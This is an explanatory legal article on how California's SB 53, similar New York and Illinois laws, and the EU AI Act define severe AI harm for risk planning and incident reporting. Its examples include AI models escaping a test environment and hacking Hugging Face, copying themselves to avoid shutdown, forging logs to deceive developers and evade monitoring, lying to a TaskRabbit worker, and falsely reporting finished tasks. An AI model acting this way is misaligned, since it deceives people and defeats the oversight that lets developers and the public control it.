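# How AI laws define severe harm for risk planning and for incident reporting

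## Planning for harm and reporting harm are separate legal duties

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to place two separate duties on the companies that develop it. A company must identify in advance the severe harm its technology could cause and take steps to prevent it. The company must also report certain incidents to a public authority. Both duties need a definition of harm, because no company can plan for every conceivable mishap or report every software error. California and the European Union (EU) each define harm differently for planning and for reporting.

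Older industries have the same two duties. Before a chemical plant opens, its operator has to plan for an explosion that may never happen, including how many people live within reach of the blast, how far the tanks should stand from the fence, and who would sound the alarm. If a valve later fails and leaks enough chlorine to put one worker in hospital, the operator has to report the leak, even though it is far less severe than the explosion in the plan. If operators reported only explosions, the authority would learn very little, while a safety plan that covered every valve in equal detail would be hard to use. The two duties are still related, because a leaking valve may be the first sign of a coming explosion.

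Lawyers use the term *ex ante* assessment for judging, before any harm occurs, what harm a model could cause and how to prevent it. The planning threshold is the size and kind of possible harm that a law requires developers to assess and manage in advance. The reporting trigger is the set of conditions under which a developer must report an event to an authority.

### Severity, probability and causation

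Severity is how bad a harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of both. Its example is also a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area.

A law has to choose between measuring risk by expected harm and measuring it by severity. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 200 people, and another has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that would kill two. Both have 0.02 expected deaths a year, but a planning threshold based mainly on severity would single out the plant that could explode. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the California Legislature enacted as *Artificial intelligence models*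 (2025), uses this kind of threshold. Its threshold, "catastrophic risk", starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Probability still matters, because almost any technology could kill 50 people through a sufficiently strange chain of accidents. SB 53 therefore requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without setting a minimum probability.

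Once an event has happened, it no longer matters how unlikely it was. The operator now has to establish causation, such as whether gas came from a failed valve and whether that gas made a worker ill. This can be difficult with AI. If a patient dies after a doctor follows a bad recommendation from diagnostic software, the cause may be the software, the doctor's judgment, the disease, or a combination that takes months to work out.

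A reporting rule has to specify how sure a company must be before it reports. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers reports about closely regulated uses of AI, sets a fairly low bar. A company must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. Graver events have shorter deadlines. If someone has died, the company must report as soon as it suspects a connection, and within 10 days. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The company may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must also investigate the incident and include a risk assessment, so reporting leads back to risk planning.

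Planning also involves causation, but only as a forecast of whether a developer's model could contribute to a disaster. A model can therefore cross a planning threshold on the day its training ends, even if it has hurt no one and broken nothing. A reporting trigger describes an event that has happened, and the first item SB 53 requires on California's incident form is the event's date.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, fit awkwardly into this scheme. A near miss has a date and a cause, like any other event, but whoever reports it has to estimate how likely it was to cause harm, much as they would when planning for future risks. Much of the disagreement over reporting rules is about whether companies can make that judgment consistently and whether the information is worth the effort.

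### From hazard to disaster

The OECD's terms, which distinguish potential from actual harm, can be used to place all of these on one scale. Perset and Aranda based the terms on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI *incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI *hazard* is an event or series of events in which any of these "could plausibly lead to" harm. Both definitions cover the same kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

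The table sets out the ladder, with an invented example in which AI software controls the chlorine in a town's drinking water.

| Term | Meaning in the OECD's vocabulary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to an incident | The software sometimes misreads a sensor |
| Near miss | An event that could have led to an incident; a type of hazard | The software orders a dangerous dose and an operator cancels it |
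| Incident | An event that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm | The dose goes through and several people feel sick |
| Serious incident | An incident that leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, to a serious breach of rights, or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | One resident dies |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | The town loses its water supply and its hospital cannot take all the sick |

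The OECD's ladder ranks events by both whether harm occurred and how severe it was, so a near miss that could have poisoned a whole town ranks below an incident that gave a few people upset stomachs. The OECD partly addresses this with another term, *serious hazard*, for anything that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Planning duties mostly concern serious hazards, while reporting duties more often begin at serious incidents. The OECD's scheme doesn't require reporting to begin there, and a law could also require reports of serious hazards.

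A single death is enough to make an incident serious. The OECD's test for a disaster is whether a community can cope, with no minimum number of victims. Sixty deaths might overwhelm a village but leave a large city's hospitals working more or less normally. California's planning threshold in SB 53 uses a fixed count and doesn't consider whether a community can cope, so the law's "catastrophic risk" and the OECD's "disaster" would cover overlapping but different events.

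These terms are not legally binding. Perset and Aranda describe seriousness as highly dependent on context and leave each jurisdiction to define it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of "incident" had emerged by July 2025, and uses the word for near misses as well as for events that did harm. People who agree that companies should report "all serious AI incidents" may therefore have quite different laws in mind.

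### Who has the duties, and who receives the reports

SB 53 applies to developers of the largest general-purpose models. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

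The law requires only large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines as four categories of event. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore have to report an incident even though it never had to publish a plan to prevent it.

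Developers must report incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. For risk planning, large developers must send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though the Office may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government.

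The California Legislature wanted incident reports partly because, according to its findings, they keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". That forward-looking purpose bears on how much harm should have to occur before a developer reports, even though the duty mostly concerns past events. The rules may change soon. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

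The EU's AI Act has two separate regimes, each with its own planning and reporting duties. One covers *high-risk AI systems*, meaning AI in uses that the EU regulates closely. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples: software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery or transport networks. Even a simple program can qualify, because the category depends on how the AI is used. The provider, normally the company that sells the system under its own name, must report a "serious incident." *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of reporting as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust.

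A provider of a high-risk system usually reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, made an exception for systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers report incidents involving these systems to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, which forwards the relevant information to a national authority. For example, a company that sells a CV-sorting tool based on its own language model would report to the AI Office, while a competitor that licenses somebody else's model for the same purpose would normally report to a national regulator. The exception does not cover some systems, including AI in products such as medical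 devices.

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the same amending law postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On the most natural reading, the duty to report covers no systems until those rules apply.

The AI Act's other regime covers *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the EU's category for the most capable models of the kind that power chatbots. It applies to the model itself, however it is used. Providers must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a form of large-scale harm, without numerical thresholds. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious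 incidents* (2025) records that the Commission issued a separate form for these reports in November 2025. Unlike the high-risk rules, the general-purpose rules already apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, dates them from August 2025 and the start of enforcement from August 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where those incidents affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response.

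Whether an incident must be reported can depend on a law's definitions. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI informed the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required a report in this case but might not in the next one. SB 53 did not cover the event, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls that a mistake.

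If the law defined severe harm the same way for planning and reporting, developers would report exactly the harms they had to plan for. But a threshold of 50 casualties would produce almost no reports, and a duty to plan for every reportable event could draw attention away from the few dangers that might kill thousands. Should the two definitions match, and if not, how should they differ?

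## How California defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in adjacent subdivisions, (c) and (d), of section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The exact wording matters because developers have little official guidance on it. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page through which the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports, refers readers to the text of the bill and does not interpret the definitions.

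### Catastrophic risk

Under subdivision (c), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets conditions on its likelihood, the developer's contribution to the harm, the size of the harm, and what the model would be doing.

The law's test for likelihood is whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", but it defines neither word. Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a mass poisoning at 1 in 10,000 might dismiss the risk as immaterial, while a regulator might object that those odds would be unacceptable for a chemical plant. The developer decides first, because its own framework sets the thresholds for which capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk".

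The developer's activities must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser connection than causing it. If a terrorist group carries out a chemical attack, a model that corrected the group's failed recipe could have materially contributed to the deaths, even though the group was the main cause. The activities that count are the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so a catastrophic risk can exist before any customer uses the model. Storage covers unreleased models that thieves could steal, and use covers the company's own internal work.

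The harm must exceed one of two thresholds in SB 53: death or serious injury to 50 people, or $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The law doesn't combine casualties with property losses, so an event that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would meet neither threshold. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity doesn't count. If a cyberattack destroyed company records worth $300 million and reduced the company's market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count. It is less clear whether income lost while a business's systems are down counts as lost property.

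All of this harm must arise from a "single incident", another term the law doesn't define. Sixty deaths from one gas release would qualify, unlike the same number from unrelated accidents over a year. Other cases are harder to classify. If an unsupervised AI agent took $10,000 from each of 200,000 bank accounts over three months, the losses would total $2 billion, but the risk of such a campaign would be catastrophic only if the thefts counted as one incident.

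### What the model would have to do

Besides causing large-scale harm, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things. The most familiar is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A person carries out the attack, so the model doesn't need to act on its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing on the bill, explains the concern by comparing a model with a search engine. A search engine might point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making a previously unknown one.

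The law also covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law therefore treats hacking differently from weapons. A hacker who directs a model step by step through a $2 billion attack is supervising it, so this part of the definition probably wouldn't cover the attack, even though the law would cover comparable help with a nerve agent.

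The comparison with human crime is also hard to apply because murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and the law gives no method for attributing one to a model. Plain accidents probably don't qualify. For example, a model that controls the chlorine in a town's drinking water might misread a sensor and poison 200 people. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence but not of murder or assault. California therefore wouldn't treat the risk of that accident as catastrophic, however many people it harmed, unless the model had also escaped somebody's control.

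The remaining kind of conduct is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which doesn't require a crime or deception. A model that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down is a clear example. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules, is much less clear, because the model is in one sense outside the developer's control but is doing exactly what the user wants. If jailbreaks count, the definition would again cover many attacks that humans direct.

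### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from another source. A model that repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook adds little to the danger the textbook already poses. The Assembly committee links the definition to an expert group's report that preceded the bill and recommended concentrating on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already created. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it wouldn't cover an AI agent that uses a published technique to break into a power company.

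The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which seems to cover, for example, a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model. It also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This last exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it makes clear that a developer doesn't have to plan for every failure of a product in which its model is a minor component.

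### Critical safety incidents

Subdivision (d) is much shorter. It lists four categories of event, and an event has to fit only one. The law doesn't name the categories, so this table uses descriptive names.

| Category | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
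| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | "Harm", with no size stated |
| Loss of control | A frontier model is out of control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | None |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. But stealing them is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Legislators added that condition in the final amendments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary of the law. The duty to report can therefore arise long after the theft. If thieves copied a model in January and used it in July to disable a hospital's systems, and a patient died as a result, the theft would become reportable in July.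 The developer would also have to learn that the attackers had used its model, which they would have every reason to hide.

The loss-of-control category has the same injury requirement and no minimum number of victims. Suppose a frontier model operating a warehouse robot ignores a command to stop, and the robot breaks a worker's arm. The developer must report the incident if it counts as a "loss of control". The law doesn't define that phrase, and it isn't quite the same as "evading the control" in the definition of catastrophic risk. For example, people could lose control of a model because a network connection fails, even if the model hasn't evaded control, as it might by finding a way around a restriction.

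The exclusions from catastrophic risk don't apply to either of these categories, because neither uses that term. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model, lost control of it, and somebody was injured as a result, that would still be a critical safety incident, even though the developer wouldn't have had to count the same risk as catastrophic when planning. The law doesn't apply, however, where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

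### Events that meet one definition but not the other

A full-scale catastrophe meets both definitions, because critical safety incidents include harm from any catastrophic risk that comes true. A smaller event may meet one definition but not the other, as the hypothetical events below show.

| Event | Would a risk of this event be catastrophic? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised AI agent carries out a cyberattack that causes $1.5 billion in damage | Yes | Yes, as catastrophic harm |
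| A model controlling a robot ignores a stop command and breaks a worker's arm | No, the harm is too small | Yes, as a loss of control |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not from the theft alone, but possibly from what the thieves could do next | No |
| A model evades its operator's control and destroys $200 million of data | No, the harm is too small | Only if the catastrophic-harm category covers smaller harms |
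| A chatbot's mistaken medical advice kills one patient | No | No |

The stolen weights are perhaps the most surprising case. A large developer's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but the developer doesn't have to report the theft when it happens. It does have to report the broken arm, even though that injury is far below the planning threshold.

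A single bodily injury is enough harm for the weight-security and loss-of-control categories. Property damage of any amount, including the $200 million in this case, can qualify only under the catastrophic-harm category, where the law's wording can be read in two ways.

### Two readings of "harm"

The full definition of this category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". In a hypothetical case, a developer concludes before releasing a model that it could help someone make a nerve agent and kill hundreds of people. A group then uses the model to make the agent and releases it in a railway station, but the batch is weak and three people go to hospital.

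On the full-scale reading, the developer doesn't have to report this attack under the catastrophic-harm category. A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of harm above one of the two thresholds, so it materialises only when harm of that size occurs. On the any-harm reading, the developer does have to report the attack, because the risk was catastrophic when the developer assessed it, the feared attack took place, and the three injuries are "harm resulting from" that attack.

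The full-scale reading follows the definition more closely. If someone warns that a bridge may collapse and one paving stone falls off, most people wouldn't say that the risk had materialised. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) assumes this reading without arguing for it, describing the harm requirements as ranging from bodily injury to the 50-person and $1 billion figures. The Assembly committee's analysis also gives this reading some support. It records that late changes to the bill limited certain incident categories to events that actually cause harm, and legislators narrowing the list may not have meant to leave one category open to harm of any size.

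The law's purpose supports the any-harm reading. The California Legislature wanted authorities to hear about "emerging" risks, and it instructed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". It used the word "harm" with no minimum, though it could have repeated the two numbers or written "a catastrophe". The Assembly committee describes the reporting system as a way to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which would be difficult if developers had to report property damage and weapons attacks only once they were already catastrophes. The full-scale reading would also, oddly, require a developer to report a worker's broken arm but not three victims of a nerve agent that its model helped to make.

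One of the committee's examples of urgent notification goes further than either reading. It describes a developer detecting that its model "helped develop a bioweapon". An unreleased weapon has not yet hurt anyone, so discovering it would not meet any of the three categories that require harm. The duty to notify an authority within 24 hours applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer could therefore learn of a planned attack that posed an imminent threat to life and have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, although other laws might require it.

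The full-scale reading is probably the safer prediction of what a court would decide, because the numbers are part of the definition of the risk itself, but a developer couldn't comfortably rely on it. The state's own position is only weak evidence. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". That fits the full-scale reading, but it would also be true if the risk had never been catastrophic.

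### The deception category

Only the deception category covers near misses. It does not require injury or damage, but an event must meet all five of its conditions.

The model has to use "deceptive techniques". Writing false log entries to make its activity look routine would be a clear example. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, particularly if it depends on what an AI agent intended. A model that escaped its test environment through a weakness, without hiding anything, might not be deceptive even though the escape could be more dangerous than a forged log entry.

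To count as a critical safety incident, the deception must be "against the frontier developer". The Assembly committee recounts a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision. Even outside a test, that lie wouldn't count, because it deceived the worker and not the developer. Deceiving a customer wouldn't count either, such as when a company's AI agent secretly disables the company's monitoring software but the model was supplied by another developer. The definition of catastrophic risk is broader on this point, because it covers evading the control of a user as well as a developer.

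The model must also deceive the developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. A model that falsely claims to have finished a coding task has misled its developer but may not have weakened any safeguard. The word "to" might refer to the model's purpose or only to the effect of its actions. The difference matters because investigators can observe an effect more easily than a purpose.

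The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers deliberately tempt models to deceive them in tests, and without this exemption a company that tested thoroughly would have more to report than one that hardly tested. The exemption covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deception itself. If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, the developer can't rely on it. Arnold and Llerena make this point about the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test of hacking ability.

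Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition makes reporting depend on the threshold used for planning. Even if nobody has been hurt, the developer has to judge whether the episode shows a greater chance of harm on that scale from one of the listed kinds of conduct. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet in the Hugging Face case, partly because most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm to some degree.

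The law doesn't specify what the increase in risk should be measured against. If it is measured against the developer's previous assessment, a developer that had already rated its model as highly dangerous could argue that an episode of deception revealed nothing new, while a more optimistic developer would have to report the same behaviour. Comparing the model with an earlier one, or with a model that behaves as intended, would avoid this problem.

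### Three standards of injury

SB 53 uses three terms for injury and defines none of them. People who suffer a "serious injury" count towards the 50-person planning threshold. The weight-security and loss-of-control incident categories require only "bodily injury". The 24-hour reporting rule applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury".

The phrases differ in how severe an injury must be. A sprained wrist is a bodily injury, so a loss of control that caused one would be reportable, but the sprain probably isn't serious enough to count towards the 50 or to make the incident urgent. The term "bodily injury" sets no minimum severity, but courts may read one into it, since the Legislature probably didn't want a state emergency agency to receive reports about bruises.

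The terms may also differ on psychological harm. "Bodily" and "physical" limit an injury to the body, but "serious injury" has no such limit. Suppose an unsupervised model ran an extortion campaign that left 60 people with severe psychiatric illness and no physical wounds. One could reasonably argue that all 60 suffered serious injuries, which would make the risk of such a campaign catastrophic. None would have a bodily injury in the ordinary meaning of the phrase. It is equally possible that the drafters saw no difference between the terms, but courts often assume that a legislature that chose different words meant different things.

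### The whistleblower definition

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident a second time, in section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who raise concerns. This definition covers unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, bodily injury, "or damage to, or loss of, property". It also refers throughout to foundation models, so it includes general-purpose models below the computing threshold for a frontier model. The codified text on FindLaw, as of January 2026, has the same wording.

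The two codes' definitions differ most when a thief uses stolen model weights to empty a bank account. That is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but under the Business and Professions Code it is one only if someone is hurt or the loss is large enough for the catastrophic-harm category. Arguably, the theft itself also qualifies under the Labor Code because weights are valuable property, although a company whose weights have been copied still has the originals.

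The Labor Code uses the broader definition only to determine who is a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't expand the duty to report to the state. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. The Institute finds it unclear who belongs to this group. A security engineer who protects a smaller model's weights from financially motivated thieves has a better claim to be covered because the Labor Code mentions property.

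To make a protected disclosure, a covered employee must still have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. The engineer could therefore be a covered employee because of a possible $50,000 theft, yet have no special protection for warning about a danger of only that size.

### New York and Illinois

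Two other states have adopted California's definitions, including their ambiguities. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same planning threshold, the same four incident categories, and the same exclusion for losses in equity value. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

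The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also repeats both definitions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same effective date for it as for New York's law, but the Illinois duty to publish a framework begins only in 2028. So for a year, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents but not to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. Illinois uses a single definition of an incident throughout its law, so its definition of a covered employee doesn't include California's extra wording on property.

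Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as an emerging common model for state regulation. Because the laws share definitions, developers don't have to classify the same event in three different ways, though the deadlines and some other duties differ. An event outside California's definition, such as a theft of model weights that causes no harm, will normally fall outside the other two as well. A California court's decision on the meaning of "harm" wouldn't bind courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there would have good reason to consider it.

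New York has the most freedom to adjust its rules without a new statute. Its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services issue regulations, which may include further reporting requirements. California annually reviews only which models and companies its law covers. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology asks for public input on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't cover the 50-person threshold or the four incident categories, which the Legislature would have to amend.

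## How the EU defines systemic risk and serious incidents

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk in point 65 and a serious incident in point 49. Neither definition specifies a number of victims or a sum of money, as California's planning threshold does. Systemic risk concerns large-scale harm to the public, while one person's death is enough to make an incident serious.

### Systemic risk

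To be systemic, a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

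The value chain matters because one flaw can affect many products at once. Suppose attackers discover a phrase that makes a model approve fraudulent payments. If only one shop uses the model, that shop loses some money, but if 300 banks have built payment software on it, the same phrase could disrupt a large part of Europe's banking system in an afternoon.

The EU's definition of systemic risk covers more kinds of harm than California's "catastrophic risk". A model that led thousands of employers to reject applicants from ethnic minorities could pose a systemic risk through its effect on fundamental rights, even if it caused no deaths or property damage. But the EU's definition is narrower in another way, because it is tied to the EU market. Even a disaster that killed many people might not count if it affected only people in Brazil.

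It is unclear how much the word "specific" excludes. Small, older models can already write convincing scam emails, so a provider could argue that scams are not specific to the most advanced models. A regulator might answer that an advanced model can run a million personalised scams without human help, which is a different risk. California's exclusion for publicly available information raises a similar question about what a new model adds.

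Who has to make these judgments depends mainly on how much computation was used to train the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so some models trigger planning duties in the EU but not under SB 53.

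Each provider has a large say in how much risk is too much. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to setting their own criteria for accepting systemic risks and to deciding on that basis whether to proceed with a model (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial web edition of the text). Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All but manipulation closely resemble the conduct on California's list.

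### The four harms that make an incident serious

A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm. The Act doesn't define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples, including misclassifications, temporary downtime and significant drops in accuracy. These happen every day, so what a company must report depends almost entirely on the list of harms.

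The Act required the Commission to publish the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission released only a draft, for comment, that September. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. None appears to have replaced the draft as of early December 2026. The draft covers only high-risk systems, and several of its lists contain blank placeholders. It is still the fullest account of how the Commission understands the four harms.

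An incident counts as serious if it leads to even one death or serious harm to one person's health. The European Commission says serious harm includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and temporary or permanent impairment of part of the body or its functions. A robot that breaks a worker's arm would therefore cause serious harm. The Commission also includes psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities, such as day-to-day functioning. California's incident categories, which refer to "bodily injury", probably exclude such an illness.

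A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. The Commission would call a disruption serious if, for example, it might create an imminent threat to life. It judges irreversibility by whether engineers must rebuild physical infrastructure, whether soil or water is contaminated, and whether essential records are permanently lost. Suppose faulty software cuts off a region's electricity for three days, after which engineers restart the grid with no lasting damage. The blackout would be serious but reversible, so it wouldn't meet this test. If it killed a patient who depended on a ventilator at home, however, the death would make it a serious incident anyway. A one-hour fault that permanently erased a city's only register of births could meet the test for disruptions.

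The next harm is an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. It differs from the other three because the breach itself is the harm. If a hiring tool rejects a candidate because of her ethnicity, that is an infringement even if she wouldn't have got the job anyway. The Act also leaves out the word "serious" here, so on a plain reading her case alone would be reportable.

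The Commission disagrees with that plain reading. It argues that Article 73 is about serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. Its draft would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as a credit-scoring system that excludes everybody from certain neighbourhoods. The concern about volume is reasonable, but the Act's wording gives the Commission little support. The EU's legislators used the word "serious" for the other three harms but not for infringements of rights. The OECD's definition of a serious incident, which is otherwise very close to the EU's, does require a "serious" violation of rights.

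For property, the European Commission looks mainly at whether the damage leaves a thing unfit for its intended use. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a machine bought for €40,000, the minimum would be €2,000. California's planning threshold for property damage, more than $1 billion, is several hundred thousand times higher. The Commission would also consider an object's historical value, the effect on people's livelihoods, and whether the property can be restored. Because the test is a percentage, €3,000 of damage to the €40,000 machine would pass, but €3 million of damage to a €100 million factory would fail unless the broken part is treated as a separate piece of property. The Commission adds that seriousness should generally reflect the scale and monetary value of the harm, which may help with such cases.

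The Commission gives less guidance on serious harm to the environment and draws on two other EU laws, on environmental liability and environmental crime. Whether the harm is serious depends on the area's original condition and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage. If software at a treatment plant released sewage into a large river that recovered within days, the harm might not be serious, but it could be if the same release went into a protected wetland.

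The four harms that define a serious incident don't include harm to democracy or to society as a whole. A model that flooded an election campaign with false stories could pose a systemic risk, but this would be a serious incident only if it also caused one of the four harms, most plausibly an infringement of a law that protects fundamental rights.

### How the Commission reads "directly or indirectly leads to"

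The Commission's draft uses what lawyers call a "but for" test, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The system indirectly caused the harm. If the doctor would have missed the condition anyway, the incident would not be reportable.

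In other examples, a bank refuses a loan because of an incorrect credit score, and an employer considers only the applicants a biased tool has let through. In each case a person or an organisation makes the final decision, which is how most companies use such software. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting by pointing out that somebody else acted on its system's output.

The European Commission limits which incidents providers must report. The system must have been used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident must not result from users' unexpected errors. For example, if a manager used a CV-sorting tool to decide which employees needed medical treatment, the provider probably wouldn't have to report the consequences.

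The Commission doesn't propose applying this limit to general-purpose models. It would be hard to apply because these models have no single intended purpose. An exemption for "unexpected" use could also exclude deliberate misuse by criminals, which is one of the main dangers that providers must cover in their systemic-risk planning.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticized many terms in the definition as vague or undefined. The draft addresses part of that criticism, but some of its answers, such as the requirement that rights violations be large-scale, depend on the Commission's view of what the Act ought to cover, and a court could reject them.

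### Reports on high-risk systems

Article 73 governs reports on high-risk systems, but it leaves many of the most serious events to other laws. Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, reports only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider reports a patient's death under the EU's medical-device rules. Software that analyses medical images is normally a medical device, so providers would mostly report the Commission's example of a misread scan under those rules.

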